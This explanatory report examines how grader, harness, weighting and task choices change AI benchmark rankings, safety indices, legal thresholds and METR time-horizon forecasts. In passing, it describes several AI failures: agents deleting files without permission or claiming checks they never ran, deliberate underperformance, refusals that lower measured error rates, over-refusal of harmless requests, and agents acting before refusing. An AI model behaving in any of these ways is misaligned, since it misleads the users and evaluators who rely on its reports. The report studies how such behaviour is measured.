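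The old order of those two models was weak evidence because the 0.5-point gap between them amounted to about four of the 831 documents. The new gap is more than 6.7 points, and Flash-Lite's margin of error is only about ±0.4. The comparison with GPT-5 is less certain because GPT-5's old rate depended heavily on the effort setting and was 4.9% at the minimal setting.

The new documents are probably the main reason for the higher rates. The old ones were so easy that Qwen3-0.6B, a model small enough to run on a phone, ranked above Claude Opus 4.1. Vectara also found more hallucinations in summaries of long, complex documents than in summaries of short, simple ones. But it changed the documents, prompt and grader together, so the announcement can't show how much each contributed to the reordering. Grading one set of summaries with both versions of HHEM would isolate the grader's effect.

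A grader that makes mistakes can still rank models correctly if it makes them at the same rate for every model:

measured rate = true rate × share detected + (1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate

Suppose HHEM detects 80% of hallucinations and wrongly flags 2% of sound summaries. Model A, with a true hallucination rate of 1%, scores 2.8%, and model B, with a true rate of 3%, scores 4.3%. The order is correct even though both numbers are too high. But if A's writing style doubles its false-alarm rate to 4%, A scores 4.8% and falls behind B. Such differences mattered more on the old leaderboard, where only 1.2 points separated the top 22 models.

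Vectara's scoring rule may also favour short summaries, unlike the AI judges that prefer long answers. If one false claim fails a summary and each claim has a 1% chance of being false, a summary with four claims fails about 4% of the time and one with eight fails about 8%.

Refusals can lower a model's hallucination rate too, because Vectara counts only the documents that the model summarises. Suppose a model hallucinates on 8% of all documents but on half of the hardest 5%. If it refused to summarise the hardest 5%, its hallucination rate would fall to 5.8%, and its answer rate of 95% would still qualify it for the top 25.

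### Two harnesses for GPT-6 Astra

Changing the harness can alter a score far more than most grader changes do. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that an AI agent must work out without instructions. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people can solve every game. The nonprofit ARC Prize scores models by how many actions they need compared with people.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's results on the games it keeps private for testing:

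| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In the Standard harness, Astra can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which condenses long histories so the model can continue from them.

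The widely quoted scores of 62.7% and 99.9% come from different effort settings. When the settings match, the gap is 36 points at "max", 45 at "high" and 80 at "low". According to ARC Prize's testing policy, each score comes from a single run, so small differences may be due to chance. Chance may also help explain why Astra did better with no reasoning than with low effort in the Standard harness, but it can't plausibly explain gaps of 36 points or more at every setting.

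OpenAI had complained about the official harness before, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The company explained that the harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and deleted the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, so Sol had to work out each game again at every move. On the public games, retaining its reasoning and using compaction raised Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3%.

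The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared that 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%. But Sol's score came from the public games and Opus's from the private ones, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) notes that there was time to test Opus only at high effort. ARC Prize expects models to do better on the private games, which would put Sol further ahead. Under the official harness, however, Sol scored 7.8% on the private games and 13.3% on the public ones. If its new score fell in the same proportion, Sol would score about 22% on the private games and stay behind Opus. The published results therefore can't show which model was better.

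ARC Prize had chosen a minimal harness to measure the model rather than its engineers' work. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that Claude Opus 4.6, using a hand-designed harness, scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. In response to OpenAI, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet distinguished such harnesses from general settings that any customer can use. He accepted the general settings as long as ARC Prize reports them along with the cost, even though they make comparisons between companies less equal.

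The Provider Adapter score is more relevant to someone choosing a model, because they will usually have access to the model's memory features. The Standard harness is better for comparing how well models manage with the same limited memory, but it puts models that rely on hidden reasoning at a disadvantage.

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* overstates the harness's role in its title. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3% with the same two features, so Astra's near-perfect score probably also reflects a much stronger model, although Sol's score was on the public games.

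The choice of harness didn't affect first place when Astra launched. Even its lower score, 62.7%, was well ahead of the next-best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, at 35.0%. By 20 November, the harness could make a large difference to a model's rank. ARC Prize's *Results* gives one ARC-AGI-3 score per model without naming the harness, and lists GPT-6 second, at 99.95%, behind GPT-6.2. If the table used GPT-6's Standard score instead, GPT-6 would be seventh, behind Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 72.4%. That comparison would be unfair if the other models' scores came from the Provider Adapter harness, so readers need to know which harness produced each score to compare them.

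## How stable are rankings of model safety?

Safety rankings can reliably separate models whose scores are far apart, but the order near the top often depends on how a maintainer defines safety. In one benchmark's published results, two leading models swap places when refusing harmful requests makes up more than 69% of the score and answering harmless ones makes up the rest.

### What the rankings measure

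Until recently, most developers chose their own safety tests. In *HELM Safety*, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) cite a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, only 12 of which had been used to evaluate leading models by March 2024. They combined five benchmarks and ran 24 models on all of them. Several maintainers now publish safety rankings, but these rankings measure different things.

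Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a Safety Index on 1 December. The index covers harms that nearly everyone condemns and leaves out bias, manipulation and other areas where the right response is a matter of judgment. Arena's Alignment Index measures failures in ordinary agent sessions, such as deleting files without permission or claiming to have run checks that the model never ran. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to defeat a model's safeguards, as it explains in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

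MLCommons, an industry consortium, launched AILuminate in December 2024 to grade chat models on 12 categories of hazard. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies instead of models, so a company's rank can depend on its published policies and governance as well as its products.

| Ranking | Covers | How results become a rank | Leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Safety Index | 56 models | Mean of refusals on harmful requests and answers to harmless ones across five tests, with more weight on refusals | – |
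| Arena Alignment Index | 27 models, 90,000 sessions | Failure signals, including unauthorised actions, false attribution and deceptive completion | GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 among the highest |
| FAR.AI AI Security Leaderboard | 4 models | Estimated cost of finding an attack that works on over three quarters of harmful requests in a domain | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
| MLCommons AILuminate | Chat models | AI graders find the share of unsafe answers, which determines one of five grades relative to a reference | Claude 3.5 Haiku and Sonnet in the top group at launch |
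| Future of Life Institute AI Safety Index | 9 companies | Experts grade each domain from A+ (4.3) to F (0) | Anthropic |

The results for xAI's Grok models show why these rankings are not interchangeable. Grok 4.7 was among the leaders on Arena's index, while Grok 4.5 was the weakest of the four models FAR.AI tested. xAI may have improved its safeguards between the two versions, but a single model could also get both results. A model that follows its user's instructions closely will leave the user's files alone and may also help with an attack when asked.

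FAR.AI's results separate the strong models from the weak ones but don't rank the two strongest. Finding an attack that worked on Grok 4.5 in every domain cost $58, and breaking Gemini 3.1 Pro also cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no such attack on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one would cost more than $14,000. Since that figure is only a lower limit for both models, either could be more secure than the other.

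The three-quarters rule could also put models with similar defences in different categories. If the best attack on model X worked on 70% of requests and the best attack on model Y worked on 80%, X would count as unbroken and Y as broken. With a limit of two thirds, both would count as broken.

AILuminate's grades are less sensitive to small differences. Most of its grade boundaries are multiples of a reference system's rate of unsafe answers, so a new reference could change many grades at once, but it could not move one model above another that gave fewer unsafe answers.

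### How much should refusing count?

A model that refused every request would get a perfect score on harmful requests and be useless. Artificial Analysis therefore also tests whether models answer harmless requests of the same type, and combines the two rates. If w is the weight on harmful requests, a weighted average is

safety score = w × (score on harmful requests) + (1 − w) × (score on harmless requests)

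FORTRESS, a benchmark from Scale AI, has suitable published scores, and a version of it is one of the five tests in the Artificial Analysis index. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) contains 500 adversarial requests, each with four to seven yes-or-no questions for grading the answers. Every harmful request has a harmless counterpart, according to Scale Labs. The benchmark gives each model an average risk score, where 0 is safest, and an over-refusal score, the percentage of harmless requests it refuses.

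The next table subtracts each score from 100 and combines the results using three sets of weights. The benchmark's maintainers publish the two scores separately, so the combined scores are only an illustration.

| Model | Risk | Over-refusal | w = 50% | w = 67% | w = 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.09 | 21.8 | 82.1 | 83.3 | 84.0 |
| o1 | 21.69 | 5.2 | 86.6 | 83.8 | 82.4 |
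| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.29 | 1.4 | 66.2 | 55.3 | 49.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.05 | 0.06 | 60.9 | 47.9 | 41.4 |

Claude is 7.6 points better than OpenAI's o1 on harmful requests and 16.6 points worse on harmless ones. If w is the weight on harmful requests, the two models tie when 7.6w = 16.6(1 − w), which gives w = 16.6/24.2, or about 69%. A maintainer could reasonably consider refusing harmful requests twice as important as answering harmless ones, which puts o1 first, or three times as important, which puts Claude first.

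The other places in the ranking are much more stable. These four models rank in reverse order on harmless requests compared with harmful ones, so every pair swaps at some weight. But o1 leads Gemini whenever w is above 8%, and Claude leads Gemini whenever w is above 28%. When refusing gets at least half the weight, only the order of Claude and o1 still depends on w.

The type of mean can also change the ranking. With a harmonic mean, which penalises a model more for a low score on either part, Claude overtakes o1 when refusals carry 66% of the weight, rather than 69%. With refusals weighted two to one, Claude would lead o1 by 83.18 to 83.13 instead of trailing by half a point.

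In some benchmarks, the mix of prompts implicitly sets how much answering harmless requests counts relative to refusing unsafe ones. XSTest has 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous and 200 unsafe ones. If all 450 prompts count equally, the harmless ones make up 56% of the score, so a model that answered everything would score 56% and one that refused everything would score 44%.

### One attempt or five?

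A maintainer also has to decide how many times to repeat a harmful request. On 3 December 2026, Arena published a separate agent safety ranking of 15 open-weight models. According to *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Arena selected 735 harmful requests from 180,000 real conversations. The requests involved cyberattacks, scams and invasions of privacy. Each model attempted every request five times without internet access, and other AI models graded the attempts.

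The models complied in about 15% of runs on average. Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, complied in 3.6%, Kimi K3.1 Pro in 8.4%, and MiniMax M3.1 Flash in 44.2%. Over five attempts per request, the models complied at least once with 28.8% of requests on average, and MiniMax M3.1 Flash did so with 68.3%.

MiniMax's increase is smaller than it would be if the attempts were independent. If the model had a 44.2% chance of complying on every attempt, whatever the request, it would comply at least once with about 95% of requests. It therefore refuses some requests consistently and accepts others most of the time.

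Two models can swap ranks when they differ in how consistently they respond to the same request. Suppose model A always complies with the same 10% of requests and refuses the rest, while model B has an 8% chance of complying with any request on each attempt. B is safer on a single attempt, complying with 8% of requests compared with A's 10%. After five attempts at each request, A has still complied with 10% of them, but B has complied at least once with about 34%. Single attempts better represent accidental or casual misuse, while repeated attempts better represent someone determined to get an answer.

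The mix of requests also matters, because models complied with 18.9% of scam requests but only 11.6% of cyberattack requests. Adding scam requests to the test would make most models look less safe and lower the rank of any model that is unusually likely to comply with them.

The harness could have an effect too. Models that began by using a tool complied in 26.9% of cases, compared with 2.1% for those that began with a written reply. Requiring a written plan before any action might therefore make agents safer, but it would change little if models are just more likely to start with a reply when a request is obviously harmful.

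### With or without the company's filters

Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' services, where a separate filter can block a request before the model answers. It runs open-weight models on its own computers without such filters, as a determined attacker could, since anyone who downloads a model can leave the filter out.

The comparison is less suitable for a company that plans to run an open model behind its own filter. Suppose an open model refuses 80% of harmful requests and a proprietary service blocks or refuses 88%. If the company's filter catches half of the harmful requests the open model would have answered, the model and filter together stop 90%, more than the proprietary service. The filter may also block harmless requests, so the company would have to measure both effects.

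Artificial Analysis chose its initial harms with help from industry partners, and its wider taxonomy of risks lists Nvidia and Microsoft as the main partners. Both companies also develop AI models, though this doesn't show that the choice of harms favoured anyone. Leaving out contested areas such as bias and privacy is also a weighting decision, because it gives them a weight of zero.

### Several kinds of safety in one average

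If safety were a single trait, the choice of tests would matter less, because a model that did well on one would usually do well on the others. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, examined this with results from 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. They used item response theory, the method that estimates the models' abilities and the questions' properties together. Three factors explained most of the differences between models:

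- refusal strictness, or how readily a model declines;
- truthfulness;
- contextual harm, where whether an answer is harmful depends on the situation.

They also note that safety benchmarks duplicate one another. An average of overlapping tests gives extra weight to whatever they have in common, even if every test has the same official weight. Suppose five of eight tests measure refusal strictness, two measure truthfulness and one measures contextual harm:

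| Hypothetical model | Refusal strictness | Truthfulness | Contextual harm | Average of eight tests | Average of three factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90 | 60 | 70 | 80.0 | 73.3 |
| Y | 80 | 80 | 75 | 79.4 | 78.3 |

X leads when the tests are weighted equally, but Y leads by five points when the factors are weighted equally. Equal weights for the factors aren't necessarily right either, since a user who worries about weapons may care little about contextual harm. Publishing the three scores separately would let readers choose how much weight to give each. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* comes close to this by reporting results by hazard, including chemical misuse, biological misuse and cheating by agents.

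Item response theory can also make safety tests shorter. For several of the benchmarks, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues could estimate a model's score from only about ten questions, each chosen based on the model's earlier answers. This cuts the cost by 97% to 99%, so a maintainer could afford to retest older models whenever it changes a method. The researchers also used the technique to detect when a developer had changed the model behind an online service, and when a model was deliberately underperforming in a simple way. Without these checks, a maintainer could mistake either one for an effect of the new method.

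### When a safety test measures reasoning

A safety score can rise because a model has become more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) found that many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with general capability and with the computing power used in training. A developer could therefore present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety.

BBQ, one of the five tests in HELM Safety, may partly measure reading ability. It asks questions about short scenes involving people from different social groups to see whether a model relies on stereotypes. Some of the scenes contain the answer, so a model that reads poorly can lose points without being prejudiced. Stanford AIMS marks two of HELM's other tests, HarmBench and XSTest, as saturated, so reading ability may affect a ranking based on all five tests more than BBQ's one-fifth share suggests.

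One way to handle the problem is a multidimensional form of item response theory, which BenchMIRT, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), applies to 100 models and 16 benchmarks. In a version with two abilities,

P(safe answer) = 1/(1+exp(-(a1·θ1 + a2·θ2 − b)))

Here θ1 could be a model's caution and θ2 its reasoning ability. The parameters a1 and a2 describe how much a question depends on each, and b is the question's difficulty. If a2 is large, the question partly tests reasoning.

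An average score can't separate a model's caution from its reasoning ability. Suppose a safety test weights caution at 70% and reasoning at 30%. Model A scores 80 for caution and 60 for reasoning, which gives it an overall score of 74. Model B scores 75 for caution and 80 for reasoning, which gives it 76.5, so it ranks first despite being less cautious.

However, removing the reasoning component would not always improve the ranking. A model sometimes needs to reason well to recognise that an innocent-looking request is part of a harmful plan, and a model that misses this is less safe in practice. The adjustment makes sense for ranking how well developers have trained their models to behave, but the unadjusted result may be more useful to someone choosing which model to deploy.

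### What counts as a harmful answer?

Two safety graders can rank models differently even if neither misreads an answer, because some harmless answers aren't refusals. Suppose model X refuses 90% of harmful requests and gives dangerous help with the other 10%, while model Y refuses 80%, gives safe general information in 15% of cases, and gives dangerous help in 5%. A grader that counts refusals ranks X first, by 90% to 80%, but one that looks for dangerous content ranks Y first, because 95% of Y's answers are safe, compared with 90% of X's.

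The Artificial Analysis version of FORTRESS counts refusals, while the original grades the content of answers with yes-or-no questions and a panel of AI judges. Models could therefore rank in a different order on the two versions even if they gave the same answers.

*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly et al., 2024) compared several automatic graders with human scores on the same answers. It used each grader to rank attack methods by how much harmful help they produced. The ranking from a grader that searched for standard refusal phrases was negatively correlated with the human ranking, while the ranking from the study's own fine-tuned grader had a Spearman correlation of 0.90 with it. The study ranked attacks rather than models, but a search for refusal phrases would also treat models unequally if they word their refusals differently.

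HarmBench shows why comparing two published leaderboards is a poor substitute for this kind of test. It combined 400 harmful requests with 16 attack methods and graded the responses with a classifier based on Llama 2. HELM sends the same requests directly and uses its own grader. If a model ranks differently on the two, the cause could be the attacks or the grader.

Agents raise another problem because they can do harm before they reply. In 29.5% of the cases that 凤凰网 describes, a model in Arena's test acted before it refused. A grader that read only the final message would record a refusal, while one that examined the whole session might record a failure. The choice of grader could therefore reorder models that differ in how early they refuse.

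### Two editions of the company index

The top of the Future of Life Institute's ranking barely changed between December 2025 and July 2026. The table compares the overall scores in the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) with those in eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026).

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 |
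| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 |

Adding a ninth company to the index could not directly affect these three scores, because experts grade each company on a fixed scale. The letter grades are less stable than the scores. The winter edition gave a score of 2.31 a C+, which starts at 2.3 on the institute's scale. By that boundary, OpenAI's loss of 0.03 points lowered its grade to a C.

Grades changed more within the information sharing domain, which had ten indicators in both editions. If the summer scorecard lists companies by overall rank, as the winter one does, Anthropic fell from A− in winter to B+ in summer and OpenAI from B to B−, while Google DeepMind rose from C to B−. xAI fell from C to D+ or lower.

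The number of indicators stayed the same, so it doesn't explain these changes. The companies may have disclosed more or less, the institute may have revised individual indicators, or the experts may have become stricter. Applying the winter indicators to the summer evidence would distinguish between the first two explanations.

DeepMind's higher grade added at least 0.4 points to its score in that domain. Because the six domains are weighted equally, this added at least 0.07 points to its overall score, but the overall score still fell by 0.07. Its grades in the other five domains must therefore have together lowered the overall score by at least about 0.14 points.

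Lower in the ranking, the order depends on rounding. In winter, xAI was fourth with 1.17 and the Chinese company Z.ai was fifth with 1.12. Averaging the Future of Life Institute's displayed letter grades for the six domains gives Z.ai 0.95 and xAI 0.88, which reverses their order. Each letter covers a range of scores, and an F covers everything from 0 up to 0.7. xAI had two Fs and Z.ai had one, so converting the letters back to numbers lowered xAI's score more.

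### Are safety ranks more fragile than capability ranks?

Safety rankings may be less stable than capability rankings, partly because safety tests can reward opposing behaviors. A model can improve its score on harmful requests by refusing more often, but this usually lowers its score on harmless ones. Capability tests involve fewer such trade-offs, since a model rarely becomes worse at physics by becoming better at programming. Earlier evidence on benchmarks in general also showed that rankings are less stable when tests disagree.

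People also disagree more about the right weights for safety scores than for capability scores. Artificial Analysis changed the weight of most capability tests by ten percentage points or less at a time, but one can reasonably weight refusals at anywhere from half to nearly all of a safety score. On FORTRESS, Claude and o1 swap places as the weight moves through that range.

On the other hand, the gaps between models are often much larger in safety than in capability. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were one point apart on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in October 2026. In Arena's agent safety test, MiniMax complied about 12 times as often as Inkling. Even the 4.8-percentage-point gap between Inkling and second-placed Kimi is about twice its margin of error, assuming the 735 requests are independent and each model always responds to a request the same way. FAR.AI's estimated costs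 differed by more than a hundredfold. Modest changes in method are unlikely to reverse gaps this large.

Safety ranks are therefore not always more fragile than capability ranks. Models with similar safety records can swap places easily, especially if one is stricter and the other more helpful. But the order of a well-defended model and a poorly defended one can be more stable than first place on a capability leaderboard. A firmer answer would require applying the same change, such as dropping a fifth of the tests, to safety and capability results for the same models.

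OpenAI does better than Google across several safety comparisons. It ranks higher in both editions of the company index, and its GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks that broke Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. On Gray Swan's test of safeguards against chemical misuse, single attacks succeeded 1.4% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time against Gemini 4 Neon. Because these tests use different models and methods, their agreement is stronger evidence than any one of them.

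High capability doesn't guarantee a high safety rank. When Google released Gemini 3 Pro in late 2025, the AI Safety Newsletter judged it the strongest model on nearly all general capability benchmarks but behind its main competitors on safety. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also found large differences between leading models. On its tests with images, GPT-5.2 came first with a safe rate of 92.14%, and Grok 4.1 Fast was well behind. Scores varied by type of risk and fell as low as 44% on harmful meanings in memes.

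*New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open-weight models as a group fared worst on a new tracker of how models behave as agents. But their results in Arena's test ranged widely, from 3.6% to 44.2%. Arena has not yet run that test on proprietary models, so the test can't show whether Inkling is safer than they are.

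## Do safety thresholds and trend forecasts depend on benchmark methods?

Safety thresholds and forecasts depend on benchmark methods, but often on different choices from those that reorder a leaderboard. In January 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, revised its main measure of progress. The models for which it listed both old and new results stayed in the same order, but METR's estimate of the speed of progress since 2023 rose by about a quarter.

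### Three uses of the same results

METR's measure, the time horizon, is the length of task that a model can complete half the time. METR expresses it as the time a skilled person would need for the task. METR (2026) gives these estimates in minutes:

| Model | Old horizon | New horizon | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
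| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |

The revision did not change the models' ranking, but it could have affected whether a model crossed a safety threshold. If a policy required extra safeguards above a two-hour horizon, o3 would have been well below the threshold before the revision and just above it afterwards. The revision also shortened the estimated doubling time for horizons from 165 days to 131.

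Rankings can also change with little effect on thresholds or forecasts. If two models with time horizons of 310 and 320 minutes swapped places, both would still be far above a two-hour threshold, and the trend would barely move.

Growth estimates depend on the distances between scores, not just their order. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal units, as the Celsius scale does, where each degree is the same amount of warming. Suppose the best models of three successive years score 10, 20 and 30, so that progress looks steady. If a maintainer stretches the top of the scale so that the last score becomes 50, progress seems to triple in the final year, although the models' order is the same. A threshold would still separate the same models as long as the maintainer adjusted it along with the scores.

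### What triggers a legal duty

A model's leaderboard rank doesn't trigger duties under the main AI laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers of such models have further duties if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses similar criteria. Benchmarks become relevant once the law applies, because SB 53 requires large developers to publish their own thresholds for catastrophic capabilities and explain how they assess them.

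The EU's AI Act gives benchmarks a more direct role. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold using the criteria in Annex XIII, which include benchmark results, model size, training data, computing power and number of users. The annex doesn't name a benchmark or set a score. The Act comes closest to using rank when it defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. A model can meet this relative standard without ranking first.

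Compute and benchmark scores can point in opposite directions, as these estimates from Epoch AI illustrate:

| Model | Epoch Capabilities Index | Estimated training operations | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 6.6 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 149.7 | 9.7 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Kimi K2.5 | 148.4 | 5.8 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Grok 4 | 147.1 | 5.0 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

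Grok 4 has the lowest score and is the only one of the four models above the American threshold. Epoch AI calls its figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative. DeepSeek V4 Pro is so close to the European threshold that a small error could put it on the other side.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. A model can therefore lead a leaderboard without meeting California's definition of a frontier model, although its developer may still have legal duties because of another model.

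### What triggers a company's safeguards

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a safety framework with capability thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says developers specify in advance which capabilities would pose intolerable risks without sufficient safeguards. One example is the ability to help people with basic technical backgrounds build and use biological weapons. These thresholds concern what a model can do, so even a model that ranks tenth can cross one. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, whatever that system's rank.

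To test for such a capability, a developer can ask novices to carry out a simulated task with and without the model's help. The result can depend on how strictly the task is graded. Suppose 20% of novices succeed alone and 38% succeed with the model, so the success rate is 1.9 times as high with the model. If a more lenient grader passes 30% and 48%, the multiplier falls to 1.6, although the difference is still 18 percentage points. With a danger threshold of 1.75, the model would count as dangerous only under the stricter grader.

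One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns "dramatic acceleration" of AI research, and the company has used a doubling of the pace of progress as its reference point. The company's evidence has often come from sources other than benchmarks. METR's (2026) review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report concluded that a survey of the company's staff provided little evidence about the level of risk because of its sample size, broad questions and framing.

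In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the report, the company's central estimate was just below 2 and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

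No available measure is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so "about two" would have been more accurate. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR gives each model software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and usually runs each task six times. For most tasks, it also pays skilled people to do the same work and takes the geometric mean of their successful times, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. It then fits a curve to the model's results. If a task takes a person time t, the model's chance of success is

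P(success) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate p, in the form that METR (2026) uses:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon. Suppose model A has a 50% horizon of four hours and a β of 0.5, and model B has a 50% horizon of three hours and a β of 1. A leads at 50%, but its 80% horizon is only 15 minutes, compared with 45 minutes for B. The choice of success rate can therefore change which model ranks higher.

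A safety threshold might require far more than 80% reliability, and a few faulty tasks can make measurements at that level useless. METR (2026) estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, so every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero. The same faults would have little effect on a ranking by 50% horizons.

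### How the revisions changed the trend

In the January revision, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, bringing the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, although METR had measured human times for only five of the 31. METR also moved to new software for running the tests. On the old tasks, this software lowered o3's horizon from 94 to 78 minutes and raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 122 to 164. The five models METR compared still kept their order. METR attributes most of the revision's effect to the tasks and to random noise.

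The trend became steeper because estimates fell for older models and rose for recent ones. Between the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, the horizon grew 54-fold by the old estimates and 91-fold by the new ones, or 5.7 and 6.5 doublings in 32 months. METR's own trend uses more models. Its doubling time fell from 165 to 131 days, which implies that horizons grow 6.9-fold a year rather than 4.6-fold.

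Forecasts based on these figures therefore differ. Starting from Opus 4.5's new horizon of 320 minutes, the slower trend reaches 40 hours, a working week, in March 2027, while the faster one reaches it in December 2026.

It is unclear whether the faster trend is more accurate. The two confidence intervals overlap (129 to 211 days and 107 to 161 days), and the sets of models differ slightly. METR also thinks the new tasks probably have a somewhat different spread of difficulty, since it had no strict rule for selecting them. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but METR reused its old estimates for the earliest models.

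Five weeks later, on 3 March, METR made another revision, which had the opposite effect. It removed a penalty it had mistakenly included when fitting the curves. Such penalties usually flatten a curve, which exaggerates the 50% horizon of a model that solves most of the tasks. PulseAugur's *METR clarifies AI time horizon metric, highlighting modeling assumptions and limitations* reports that the correction lowered newer models' estimates more than older ones', which would slow the measured growth.

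Some errors affect the time horizons but not their growth rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the human completion times, which METR treats as exact. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If all tasks take twice as long as METR estimates, every horizon doubles and the growth rate stays the same. The growth rate would change only if the errors differed between short and long tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test. This could happen if, for example, METR had hired stronger people for the harder tasks.

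A factor of 2.3 is a large error for a threshold. With a doubling time of 131 days, it shifts when models cross any fixed horizon by about five months.

*WeirdML Time Horizons* supports the same distinction with a different set of tasks. It estimates a horizon of about 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, roughly three times METR's 12 hours, but its doubling time of 4.8 months is close to METR's 131 days (about 4.3 months).

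Equal multiples of human time may not be equal steps in difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) allows a curved relationship between the two instead of assuming a straight line, using METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 was near the bottom of that flat stretch and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was beyond it, so some of the rapid growth between them probably comes from measuring AI ability in human time.

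By May 2026, the revised tasks had become too easy for the best models, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) used new, harder tasks and found time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

The change of tasks makes earlier forecasts hard to score. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* describes a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of 2026, which its author came to see as too low once Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February. The November figure of 27 hours is close to the original forecast, but nobody can tell how the same models would have scored on the old tasks if those had included enough long ones.

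### Do capability indices show acceleration?

The Epoch Capabilities Index estimates a single capability score from many benchmarks. Epoch AI found that growth in the best score accelerated by 90% in April 2024, while METR's time horizon accelerated by 40% in October 2024. Both measures show acceleration, but the first estimate is more than twice the second. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability and checked which curves best predicted held-out results. Three of the four measures gave strong evidence of acceleration.

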